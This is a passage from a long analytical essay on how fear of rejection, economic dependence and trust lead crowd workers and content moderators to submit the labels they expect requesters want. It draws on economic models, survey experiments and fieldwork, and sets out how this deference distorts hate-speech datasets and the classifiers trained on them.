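|---|---|---|---|
| Below 22 cents | Profit | Profit | Expected label, by up to 4 cents |
| 22 cents to $1.27 | Loss | Profit | Expected label |
| Above $1.27 | Loss | Loss | Leave the task |

In the middle range of rejection costs, a worker can make money from the task only by giving the expected label. At a rejection cost of $1, for instance, that label earns her 1 cent on average, while her own label loses her 14 cents. The calculation leaves out the small boost that each approval gives her rating, so both labels are slightly more attractive than the table shows.

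If the instructions are so vague that she has no idea what the requester wants, either label has an 89 per cent chance of acceptance, so she can't reduce the risk by changing her answer. At a $2 rejection cost, she would lose about 18 cents on average. A worker who fears rejection should therefore avoid vague subjective tasks. This fits the preference for short tasks with clear standards that McInnis and colleagues found in workers' comments. Skipping vague tasks is harder for workers with no other income, and for anyone on days when no better tasks are available.

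### Prendergast's yes-men

Economists have studied the same incentive in ordinary firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. This incentive arises from the firm's need to get people to work hard, even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can also estimate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward the employee only for how close his estimate is to hers.

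That reward encourages honest effort as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's estimate. Both are estimating the same number, so the employee's own figure is his best guess at the boss's. But if his work points to 40 and he overhears that she is thinking of about 60, he does better by reporting something in between, and she loses part of the information she hired him to find. Similarly, a labeller with no clues about the requester has no reason to depart from her own label.

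Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, because the contract that makes people work also discourages honesty. The problem arises even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average earnings. The labelling model also assumes risk neutrality. A worker who dreads a rejection because her rent is due would give the expected answer instead of her own for a smaller average gain than a risk-neutral worker would need.

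An answer key for moderation posts resembles the boss's estimate, since no later event will show whether the woman-driver joke was hateful. The comparison works best for prescriptive tasks, in which workers apply set guidelines. A worker who has studied the guidelines may apply them better than a requester who wrote the key in a hurry, but scoring her against the key gives her a reason to submit the answer she expects it to contain instead of her own. In a descriptive task, which asks for her opinion, the key contains no information about that opinion, so when she conforms to the key, the requester doesn't learn what she thinks.

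Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where no market corrects it. But the market can correct the problem only if someone notices the loss. A requester whose workers copy the answer key sees high accuracy on the gold questions and strong agreement between labellers, which both look like signs of quality. The harm may appear only later, when a classifier makes bad decisions, and the buyer may never trace those decisions to the labels. University researchers also bought many of these labels, and bad labels do not bankrupt them.

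### Telling people what a researcher expects

Psychologists have worried since the 1960s that people in experiments guess what the researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly. They call this an experimenter demand effect. It resembles an override, because the participant gives the answer someone else seems to want. Researchers have tested it on a large scale.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018) ran five surveys with more than 12,000 people for *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated well-known political experiments and told some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another version, some read the opposite prediction, with a plausible reason for it.

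On average, knowing the prediction made no difference to the results. Mummolo and Peterson ran three of the surveys on Mechanical Turk because its workers depended on requesters' approval and so seemed most likely to show an effect.

They then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the researchers' theory. The bonus affected results on Mechanical Turk. One experiment there tested whether people were less willing to support a US attack on a country developing nuclear weapons if that country was a democracy. The bonus increased the measured effect of democracy by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on attitudes to welfare recipients, the increase was five points, which was borderline statistically significant. The bonus had no detectable effect among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, or when all the bonus experiments were combined.

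De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, most of them on Mechanical Turk. Participants completed one of 11 standard economic tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Some read a mild hint that the researchers expected people to invest or give more than they normally would, and others read a mild hint that the researchers expected less. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

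A direct request changed workers' answers much more than the mild hint did. The researchers told some workers that they would "do us a favor" by giving more, and others that they would do so by giving less. The groups differed by an average of 0.6 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no label that divided workers evenly, this would be a difference of 30 percentage points, compared with six or seven for the mild hint. The conversion gives only a sense of scale, because most of the tasks used sliders and none involved moderation.

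De Quidt and colleagues also estimated that, in a task that rewarded effort, participants valued pleasing the researchers as much as a 20 per cent increase in the incentive. If the same proportion applied to a 5-cent label, pleasing the requester would be worth 1 cent. That is far less than the 30 cents at stake for a worker with a fragile rating, but more than the 0.7 cents at stake for a veteran. Veterans may therefore give the answer requesters expect mainly because they want to be helpful, as P-4 did despite her short time on the platform.

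Their theory contains the same confidence term as the labelling model. They score the researcher's wish as 1 for a high action and −1 for a low one. If a participant assigns probability q to the researcher wanting a high action, the average score is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. When the two possibilities seem equally likely, the average score is zero and the participant behaves naturally.

Their theory also explains how separate clues combine. Suppose a job title alone would make a worker 75 per cent sure that the requester wants "hateful", and a worked example alone would do the same. If the clues are independent, together they make her 90 per cent sure. If one instead pointed equally strongly away from "hateful", they would cancel out and leave her at 50 per cent. Several weak hints can together produce the confidence used in the 30-cent example, even if no single hint would have changed her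 guess much.

### Survey answers and reviewed labels

The weak effects in these studies are evidence against the idea that fear of rejection makes crowd workers eager to please in everything they do. The Mechanical Turk workers who took Mummolo and Peterson's surveys had ratings to protect, but they did not shift their answers towards a prediction they had just read. The economists De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that good experimental design is normally enough to deal with such effects.

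But people answering a survey about foreign policy have little reason to expect a rejection for the wrong opinion. If a requester accepts every honest-looking survey, A and B are the same, and workers earn nothing extra by giving the expected answer, even if they guess it correctly. The 25-cent bonus changed that by making payment depend on the answer. It was close to the 30 cents in the worked example, and at least some Mechanical Turk workers responded to it.

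Helping a researcher is also harder than guessing a label. A labeller only has to guess which of two buttons the requester would press. Participants in an experiment see only one version of it and have to work out how their answers should differ from those of people who see the other version. When Mummolo and Peterson told participants nothing about the hypothesis, only 33 per cent picked the right one from a list of six or seven. People who guessed right in one experiment were only slightly more likely to do so in another.

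Many survey participants also failed to take in the prediction when they were told it. Stating it explicitly raised the share who later identified it by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first Mechanical Turk survey. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports a researcher's objection that this inattention explains why Mummolo and Peterson found so little effect. If so, the effect might be larger among people who read carefully.

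Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment behaved differently in the next. Among those who had received no hints, the effect was six percentage points larger for correct guessers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference was real, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 to 21 points.

Inattention probably also makes workers less likely to replace their own judgment with the expected label, since those who skim the guidelines will miss some clues about what that label is. But labellers have more chances to learn than survey participants do, because they may judge hundreds of similar posts for one requester. A rejection partway through also gives them a reason to look for what they missed. None of these experiments included that kind of feedback or threatened to reject anyone's opinion.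 The bonus results suggest that some workers will change their answers for money, but it is unclear how many would do so to avoid a rejection.

### Opinions that survive the guidelines

Other research looks at workers who should follow the rules but let their own opinions affect their labels. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju designed a task in which workers mark statements about abortion, feminism and other disputed topics as "biased" or "neutral", or answer "I don't know". The workers get guidelines and several examples of biased and neutral statements. Each topic has two statements on either side. Afterwards, the workers say how strongly they agree with a central claim about the topic, such as that abortion should be legal.

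Researchers in a 2019 study expected people to see statements they agreed with as neutral. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) summarizes the study, reporting that workers with strong opinions did produce biased labels and that guidelines and examples were not enough to prevent this.

This counts against any claim that paid workers just give whatever labels the requester wants. It fits the labelling model if people with strong opinions care more about recording them, but a simpler explanation is that these workers may not notice the slant. Someone who believes that abortion is murder may see nothing slanted in a sentence that calls it murder. She thinks the guidelines require the label "neutral" and expects the requester to agree. She doesn't know that her label differs from the expected one, so she isn't resisting pressure.

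Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju also asked workers to label statements as they thought other people would, which let workers report their guesses honestly. Collecting such guesses alongside workers' own labels would show how often the two differ. Where they match, workers can give the expected answer without going against their own judgment. However, other workers' opinions are only a stand-in for the requester's. They matter directly when pay depends on an agreement score, but a worker who faces gold questions has to guess the answer key.

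## Economic dependence and obedience to instructions

Miceli and Posada (2022) argue in *The Data-Production Dispositif* that depending on data work for income makes workers obey instructions even when they disagree with them. A worker with a salary from another job may barely notice a rejection that costs her $2, but for a Venezuelan living on data work in 2021, that was about a tenth of a week's income.

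The interviews show clearly how workers think about the risk, but they don't separate economic dependence from other reasons to obey, such as close supervision or a belief that the requester knows best. Moderators with regular jobs also describe much the same pressure.

### Living on data work

The philosopher Michel Foucault used the word "dispositif" for a network of texts, practices and objects through which power works. Miceli and Posada studied the dispositif behind training data. They collected 210 instruction documents between 2019 and 2021, signed up for platforms, did some of the tasks, and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people who commissioned data work.

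Ten of the workers had jobs at an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires, and the other 31 lived in Venezuela and worked through three platforms. None of the platforms was Mechanical Turk, so the findings don't depend on its rules. The researchers call the firm Alamo and the platforms Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. These pseudonyms make it hard to check whether the platforms still treat workers the same way.

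The Venezuelans earned $15 to $60 a week, about $20 on average. They put the country's minimum wage at around $1 a month, so an average week on a platform paid more than a year at the minimum wage. The platforms also paid in dollars while inflation was wiping out the value of the local currency. Rodrigo had quit his job as an IT consultant for platform work because he could find no other way to earn dollars. Olivia, who had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and was afraid to work outside her home during the pandemic. "I can't risk this job either," she said, because she had no other income.

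Workers who lost their accounts could also lose money they had already earned. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, so a worker banned before then got nothing. Juan lost his credits when Workerhub banned him. He opened another account with the same email address, worked for a week, and lost that money too. He never found out why. His accuracy score had been high, and he believed that asking in the platform's chat channel would get him banned as well.

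A ban like Juan's costs far more than the $2 rejection in the choice model. A banned worker who needs ten weeks to replace an income of $20 a week loses $200. If one in 1,000 disputed labels led to a ban, each disputed label would cost her 20 cents on average, four times the pay for a 5-cent label.

Dependent workers also find it harder to turn down a bad task. Carolina, who worked for Clickrating, wanted the best-paid tasks, but the platform offered so few in Venezuela that she took whatever was available. American workers on Mechanical Turk could skip a vague moderation job and look for a clearer one, but someone in Carolina's position may have to take the vague job and work out what the requester wants.

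### Gonzalo and posts about Latinos

Gonzalo labelled social media posts for "hateful speech" on Workerhub. The instructions gave many examples, he said, but the posts were rarely so simple, and workers had to interpret the context. He said the requesters "have their parameters" and would mark his work as wrong if they did not consider a post hateful. For example, he said the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would read it differently.

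Gonzalo's case is the reverse of the woman-driver example, because he saw hatred but expected the requester to want "not hateful". If he and other Latin American workers gave the expected label, the dataset would understate hostility to Latinos even though Latinos had labelled the data.

It is unclear whether Gonzalo had guessed the requester's view correctly. Miceli and Posada reproduce instructions for a hate-speech task that count any "negativity" towards a group because of a protected attribute as hate speech. They explain that Workerhub's tasks often took these attributes from American law, which includes national origin among them. "Kick the latinos out" seems to fit that definition. Gonzalo's task may have used a different one, or the requester's answer key may have contradicted the written rules. He may also have drawn the wrong lesson from a low score. A worker who could not ask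 the requester had no way to tell which had happened.

Gonzalo also doesn't say in the published interview which label he submitted for such posts. His account shows that he disagreed with the expected label and thought disagreement would count against him. He plausibly then overrode his own view, but that is an inference.

A requester's definition conflicted more clearly with other people's judgement in a task about racist images. Miceli and Posada saw a meme that joked about burning Jews in an oven, which they considered plainly antisemitic and therefore racist. The requester had instructed workers not to count this type of content as "racist". The requester may have wanted a narrow category and covered antisemitism in another task, or may have made a mistake. In a prescriptive task, workers should mark the image "not racist" either way, but only a worker who can question the rules gives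 the requester a chance to correct a mistake.

### Yes or no, with a threat attached

Most classification tasks on the platforms offered two answers, such as "Hate Speech" and "None" in the hate-speech task. Another task, "Identify Racism", let workers say that they could not judge a post, but Miceli and Posada found that requesters generally used a third option for errors and unusable items. A worker who understood a post but considered it borderline still had to choose one of the two answers.

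Some instructions also carried threats. In one document, the requester promised a "high paying job" to workers who gave careful and accurate answers and threatened to ban those who did not. In another, the requester told people rating search results, "We value your individual opinion", and then warned that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The requester decides which opinions are low quality, even though the request for an opinion makes the task look descriptive. A cautious worker would probably give the warning more weight.

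Software enforced these standards on all three platforms. It sometimes gave a worker the same item twice and treated inconsistent answers as spam. It also scored her answers to gold questions. The researchers believed, based on interviews and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk, that it also compared her answers with the most common answer among her peers.

The repeat test penalises workers for changing their minds, although it does not favour the requester's opinion. This gives a worker who doubts her first answer a reason to repeat it. P-3, the American worker whose labels depended on his mood, might have failed the test while answering honestly both times.

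Workers on Tasksource and Workerhub could see an accuracy score at the top of the screen as they worked. If the score fell after they labeled several jokes, they might guess which label was expected, just as they might after an unexplained rejection.

Miceli and Posada describe platform workers as generally unable to send feedback to requesters, although Clickrating had space for comments in some rating tasks and Tasksource employed Latin American coaches. Requesters could still change their rules. One had written instructions for labelling sexual content in still images, then added videos without changing the text. After this confused some workers, the requester updated the document. Better channels for feedback might have led to more corrections of this kind to rules on hate speech.

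Rodolfo, who worked for Tasksource, said the platform could expel people who had followed the instructions thoroughly if their work did not match what it "wanted" or thought right.

### When the client's view seems right

When researchers asked Alamo's workers what they would do if they were unsure about an instruction, most said they would go by the client's opinion. They reasoned that the client knew what the system was for, so its interpretation was usually "the one that makes more sense". Fear of a ban can't explain this deference, because the workers had part-time or full-time salaries, although the pay in 2019 was only $1.70 an hour, Argentina's legal minimum.

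That is a sensible answer in a prescriptive task. Someone sorting vehicles for a self-driving car may not know whether the software needs to tell a police car from an ordinary one, but the client should. The reasoning is weaker when the worker is labeling a hateful joke, unless the client has a policy on jokes and the worker's task is to apply it.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, reached a similar conclusion from several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies and 24 interviews with labellers, managers and computer-vision specialists. They found that clients' interests and priorities largely determined what a label meant, whereas other researchers had mostly blamed biased labels on labellers' personal views. Clients turned their needs into instructions, managers passed them down, and labellers applied them. People at the companies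 mostly treated the categories as natural or as technical details, so few saw that anyone's judgement was being imposed.

A labeller who accepts the client's categories in this way may never feel her own judgement being overridden, because the label she would choose herself has already moved towards the expected one. This happened to P-4, an American worker, after earlier hate-speech jobs. Guaranteed pay would not change such a labeller's answers.

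Gonzalo and Rodolfo, however, saw the requester's standard as the requester's own view and objected to it. Alamo's workers may have found the client's categories easier to accept because many of their projects concerned vehicles and identity documents, which people have fewer strong opinions about.

Workers' backgrounds affect the data even when they follow instructions. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labelled images of people and clothing. Clients expected them to work quickly and impartially, almost like computers. The workers still brought their own perspectives on identity to both tasks, and social biases entered the data when clients' instructions did not explicitly address those perspectives.

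Yolima, a Tasksource worker, lost points on images of bathrooms because the American categories did not match the way she would name the parts of a shower. She wanted to give the expected label but did not know what it was. Instructions therefore have limited control over labels even when a worker is trying to follow them.

Workers can also use what freedom they have to guess the client's preferences. In one Alamo project, the client asked the team to invent its own labels for vehicles, but wanted them in "neutral Spanish" without Argentine expressions. The team spent much of its time debating which words the client would consider neutral. Their guesses depended on the Spanish they knew, so the labels reflected both their own perspective and the client's.

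### Moderators with an employer

Social networks also hire outsourcing firms to moderate posts directly. These moderators usually earn a salary, and no requester rejects their labels one by one. Instead, their employers score their decisions against company policy.

In the 2025 paper *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and colleagues used posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, to study what happens when policy conflicts with local knowledge. Several of the researchers work at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to DAIR's web page for the project, *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, the aim was to compare the expertise that such moderation needs with the expertise that platforms look for.

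*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes seven experts, including journalists and activists, who spent four months labelling posts under rules based on X's policies. Discussion reduced their disagreement from 71 per cent of posts to 40 per cent. Taking a majority vote instead would have produced a different label 51 per cent of the time. The discussions let the experts explain what a post meant, but did not necessarily give better labels, since one persuasive person sometimes won over the others.

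Such explanations mattered for an Amharic post that translates as "Clean the cockroaches". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* reports that one expert missed its meaning despite speaking the language and having been in Tigray during the war. Another expert, who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts, recognised "cockroaches" as a term that the Ethiopian government and its allies used for Tigrayans.

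The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators, who had much less room for discussion. Their outsourcing company settled disagreements by majority vote, and Iyer reports that they complained that the larger ethnic or gender group always won, whether or not it was right. Moderators could raise objections to the policy with their superiors but seldom changed anything. A quality analyst told the researchers, "We turn [moderators] into robots", and said decisions depended on the policy, not on what a moderator knew.

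In Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, Abdelkadir writes that moderators who dispute how to handle a post risk lower wages and less secure jobs. He gives the example of "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Other Ethiopians and Eritreans may use it to mean a political party or Tigrayans in general. Platforms may protect an ethnic group from attacks that they would allow against a party. So a moderator who knows how people are using the word may want to remove a post that the policy seems to permit.

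In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), moderators in Kenya described accuracy and speed scores that affected their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. One of them, Vivian, said that even small disagreements with the automated quality checks could have these effects. Aman, a moderator from Tigray, had to make instant either-or decisions about ambiguous posts on the war there, which he said hurt moderators' scores and bonuses. AlgorithmWatch gathered the accounts through a confidential survey and direct contacts, and doesn't say how many people took part. The accounts therefore show how the system can work, but not how often it penalises a sound judgement.

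Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 African moderators, mostly for Meta and TikTok, and interviewed 15 of them. The study focused mainly on mental health, but the interviews also show how people adapt to being scored. Bogale, one of the interviewees, had to keep up his "utilisation rate", a measure of how much he used the moderation system. When he ran out of videos, he opened an empty queue and kept refreshing it. Moderators also looked at images they would rather not have seen to protect their accuracy scores. Zeyneb said they couldn't rely on a tool that greyed out parts of disturbing images because they might miss a violation.

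Many of these moderators depended on their employers for more than wages. Most had moved to another country for the job, and some had expired work permits while they waited for the firm to complete the paperwork for longer ones. Badru said he was terrified whenever he saw a police officer. Zeyneb described a manager following a visiting client to the toilet so that no moderator could speak to the client alone.

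The table compares the pressure on platform workers with the pressure on employees.

| Where people worked | Who checked the labels | What a low score could cost | Who answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, until 2026 | The requester, sometimes automatically | Pay for the task and access to later jobs | The requester, if they replied |
| The Venezuelan platforms | Software | The task, or the account and any money in it | Usually nobody, but coaches at Tasksource |
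| Alamo | Reviewers and a quality department | More scrutiny, sometimes by the client | Team leaders |
| Moderation firms in Africa | Software and quality staff | Bonuses, shifts or a new contract | Supervisors |

Platform workers can face pressure to give the expected label even if requesters can't refuse to pay for their work. If a platform pays for every label but uses agreement with an answer key to decide who gets the next job, workers who disagree with the key risk losing future work, much like a moderator whose contract is up for renewal.

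Employees, however, have less guessing to do. Alamo held meetings before a project so that, as one quality analyst put it, "we all think in the same way". A team leader who explains how to treat sexist jokes helps employees apply the client's policy correctly, but in a descriptive task the leader would be telling them what opinion to report.

The requesters Miceli and Posada interviewed agreed that outsourcing firms were more expensive than platforms but produced better data, which they credited to stable teams and direct contact with managers. At Alamo, though, "quality" meant producing what the client expected, and a German engineer defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". By that standard, teams also produce better data when they have learned to defer.

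### Helping each other and pushing back

The Venezuelan workers depended on the money, but they also helped one another by sharing advice in Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord groups. Yolima's group warned members about faulty tasks that would mark them wrong "even if you have done everything ok". Estefanía disliked pornographic content and took tasks involving it only when friends in her group recommended them.

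Some members wrote guides in Spanish because most workers knew little English and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors. In one guide, a member explained a hate-speech task called "No Hatred" and offered tips, based on personal experience, for avoiding a ban.

Help from other workers can make labels more uniform without making them more honest. Miceli and Posada found that many groups wrote guides to keep members from straying from the majority's answers, since the software might treat those answers as correct. Suppose a guide advises marking every joke about women "not hateful". Workers who follow it will agree with each other and keep their scores high, and the requester can't tell that dozens of labels follow one person's advice. A guide that explains the definition of "hateful" in good Spanish would also raise agreement, but by helping workers understand the definition.

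Employees organised over pay and conditions. Alamo's workers had won regular salaries and benefits instead of contractor status, and in 2019 were negotiating for remote work and better health cover. In Africa, more than 150 moderators founded the African Content Moderators Union, and some sued the platforms and outsourcing firms. Nathan, who had moderated for Meta, believed that suing had got him blacklisted, and that nobody in the industry would hire someone who had sued an employer.

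Smaller refusals also cost money. Shuman said his company had made weekend team-building events compulsory and threatened to deduct the expenses from the pay of anyone who stayed away. His colleagues replied that the company could deduct what it liked but could not force them to go.

In the United States, Turkopticon began as software and became a workers' organisation. Irani (2025) traces its history from 2009 to 2024 in *Turkopticon*. The Data Workers' Inquiry also recruited people who were already organising. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues report in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that 25 workers from ten countries took part between 2023 and 2025 and produced 21 works about their jobs, including reports, films and comics.

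These examples show that economic need does not make people accept whatever an employer or platform does. They are weaker evidence about labeling, because the workers challenged their pay, contracts and compulsory weekends, and none of these accounts describes someone submitting a label knowing that the requester would mark it wrong. A worker might reasonably choose the label she expects the requester to want on a single post, where she would be alone in risking her score, and save her resistance for a dispute in which colleagues would support her.

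### Whether dependence is the cause

The strongest evidence that economic dependence makes workers defer to instructions is their own reasoning. Olivia could not risk losing her account, Carolina had few other tasks to choose from, and Rodolfo felt he had to follow instructions or face expulsion. Their explanations are consistent with one another, and Miceli and Posada found that the instruction documents contained the same threats workers described in interviews.

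But Miceli and Posada did not compare the obedience of similar workers who needed the money to different degrees. They had no group of financially secure workers at the same firm to use as a comparison, because nearly everyone they interviewed was poor or living through an economic crisis. Alamo's hiring policy also favored dependent workers; Natalia, a project manager, said the company preferred not to hire candidates who seemed able to find work elsewhere.

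Comparing Alamo with the platforms doesn't settle whether economic dependence makes workers more obedient. Alamo's workers had steadier incomes and still deferred to clients, but they also lived in a different country, did different tasks and had managers who explained what clients wanted. Several were grateful for the job, and gratitude may make someone follow instructions as readily as fear does. Nati and her mother had both been out of work when Alamo hired Nati, who said that she now had "a desk, a future".

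Miceli and Posada recruited the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts, so workers who relied on shared guides were probably over-represented. Platforms had also permanently banned some workers. If they banned independent-minded workers more often, those who remained would look obedient even if nobody had changed a label out of financial need.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Milagros Miceli is an author of the Latin American study, the 2020 study of image labelling and the 2026 survey of African moderators. Researchers who share a view of power at work may ask similar questions and notice similar answers. The AlgorithmWatch accounts and the American interviews provide some separate support, although P-9, who followed his "overlord" to get paid, could have reasoned that way without being as poor as Olivia.

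In the choice model, two workers who each earn $20 a week from a platform lose the same amount if it bans them, even if one of them also has a salary. Dependence increases the pressure to follow instructions only if the worker without a salary would take longer to replace the income or would suffer more without it. Both were probably true of Olivia, who needed the money for insulin. They may not be true of a student who has no other income but lives with her parents.

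An experiment could separate the effect of need from that of the threat of penalties. Researchers could recruit 200 people who live on work from the same platform and give a random half of them an extra $20 a week for eight weeks. This would cost $16,000 in all and double the income of a worker earning the Venezuelan average. The recipients would still face the platform's penalties but could better afford them, because they would keep the money even if the platform banned them.

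Everyone would label the same posts and confidentially report both the label they believe is right and the one they think is expected. If workers defer because they need the money, those with the extra money should stick to their own labels more often when the two differ. If both groups defer equally, the threat of a ban or trust in the requester would be a more likely explanation than financial need.

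## What the pressure does to moderation datasets

A worker may give the expected label out of need, fear or trust, but the requester sees only "hateful" or "not hateful". The effect on the dataset depends on whether the requester asked her to apply a definition (a prescriptive task) or to give her own opinion (a descriptive task).

### Where deference helps

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), which proposes ways to fit the definition of hate speech to the task, points out that most of the datasets it examined are for training yes-or-no classifiers. Such training needs consistent labels, so most of these datasets should ideally be prescriptive. If that is right, P-4 had the correct attitude for most moderation work when she said requesters were not looking for her opinion.

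Röttger and colleagues add that prescriptive guidelines put the belief behind a dataset in writing, so outsiders can read it and object. They also consider disagreement among workers useful in a prescriptive task, because it means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the requester can fix both problems.

When workers guess what the requester wants, they can hide gaps in the guidelines. Suppose the guidelines don't mention jokes, and all the workers conclude from the job title that the requester wants sexist jokes marked "hateful". Their labels agree, so the requester sees no sign of a gap. A classifier trained on those labels then learns a rule about jokes that nobody wrote down or approved.

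*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on crowdsourced labels, warns that workers tend to judge ambiguities from the requester's standpoint, often with little idea of what the labels are for. This warning comes from the fieldwork by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang at image-labelling companies, so it is not separate evidence about crowd platforms.

In a descriptive task, guessing the researcher's opinion distorts the data even when the guess is correct. If a researcher wants to know how many people find the woman-driver post hateful, and her workers correctly guess her answer and give it as their own, her dataset will present her opinion as public opinion. Röttger and colleagues compare descriptive labelling to a survey and note that representing a population takes dozens of labellers per post, if not hundreds. Even hundreds of labellers won't show what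 the population thinks if they are all guessing the same researcher's opinion.

### When three workers change their answers

Suppose ten workers label the woman-driver post. Four find it hateful, but three of those four submit "not hateful" because they believe the requester wants that label.

| | Own labels | Submitted labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Hateful" | 4 | 1 |
| "Not hateful" | 6 | 9 |
| Majority label | Not hateful | Not hateful |
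| Pairs of workers who agree | 21 of 45 (47%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |

Most requesters would prefer the submitted labels because the majority answer is the same and agreement is much higher. But the share of workers who call the post hateful has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, and the one remaining dissenter now looks inattentive.

Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for how common each label is, but this offers only partial protection. If every post in the dataset were like this one, alpha would be −0.11 both before and after the switch. But real datasets contain a mixture of posts. Suppose 20 posts in 100 are open threats that all ten workers mark "hateful", and the other 80 are jokes that four workers mark "hateful" and six do not. Alpha for the workers' own labels would be 0.15. If three of the four switch to the majority label on every joke, alpha rises to 0.60, although no majority label changes.

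The requester could easily mistake that rise in agreement for better data. Röttger and colleagues write that when a task invites opinions, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the dataset or the workers' performance. They accept agreement as a useful but noisy measure in prescriptive tasks. Workers making the same guess are one source of that noise.

The majority label survived in this example because all ten workers voted, but many requesters buy only three labels per post. If 40 per cent of a large pool of workers honestly call a joke hateful, "hateful" will win a vote of three about 35 per cent of the time. If override cuts the share of workers who choose that label to 10 per cent, "hateful" will win less than 3 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on such jokes would learn that they are almost never hateful, when people disagree about them.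 Some classifiers learn from the share of workers behind each label instead of the majority, but they would still learn 10 per cent instead of the honest 40.

Majority voting is good at removing mistakes that workers make independently. If each worker has a 20 per cent chance of mislabelling a post, the majority vote of three workers is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that of 11 workers about 1 per cent. But if one post in five contains a misleading clue that leads every worker to the same wrong guess, the majority will be wrong on a fifth of the posts, however many labels the requester buys.

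### A different question and a different classifier

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what happens to a classifier when its training labels lean in the same direction. The researchers had Mechanical Turk workers label 2,000 comments from online forums. One group said whether each comment contained obscene language, a threat, or negative remarks about a personal characteristic such as race or religion. Another group read forum guidelines that banned the same three things and said whether the comment broke them. Twenty workers from each group labelled every comment. The researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, using an invented dress code, school-meal policy and pet policy.

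Workers who described what an item contained gave answers that implied a violation more often than workers who judged whether it broke the rules. The two questions should have given the same result, since a comment breaks the rules if it contains any of the three things. The gap was under eight percentage points for comments and clothes, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A gap also remained when a third group answered the same questions as the first but knew more about their purpose, for example that the researchers wanted to know whether a comment was respectful.

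Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge whether a rule was broken give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong decision could harm someone. Random clicking may also explain part of the gap. Someone who clicks at random on three yes-or-no questions will say "yes" to at least one of them 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a single question. If one worker in ten did this, it would produce a gap of almost four percentage points. But random clicking can't explain why workers who described the contents also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, and the researchers used attention checks to screen out careless work.

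The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of answers and tested them against the answers about rule-breaking. Classifiers trained on the descriptions of contents wrongly flagged more items in all four settings. On average, training on the descriptions reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For the forum comments, training a small language model on the answers about rule-breaking rather than the descriptions raised its accuracy by 5.5 per cent. Moving to a larger model without changing the labels raised it by only 2.1 per cent. The results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, so they are less certain than the results for images.

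A modest bias in one direction therefore did as much harm as a large amount of random error. Workers' shared guess about what the requester wants could do similar harm, because it also biases labels in one direction. Balagopalan and colleagues could see the problem only because they trained classifiers on descriptions of the content and tested them against judgments about whether it broke the rules. If the same guess biases both the training labels and the test labels, the classifier will score well despite the bias.

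Pay and approval ratings are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups needed an approval rating above 98 per cent and the researchers aimed to pay everyone at least $12 an hour. But the researchers did not ask workers which answer they thought was wanted. Some workers may have read the question about rule-breaking as a request for caution, in which case the gap partly reflects their guesses about what the researchers wanted, as well as their willingness to give the benefit of the doubt.

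### Beliefs that still affect labels

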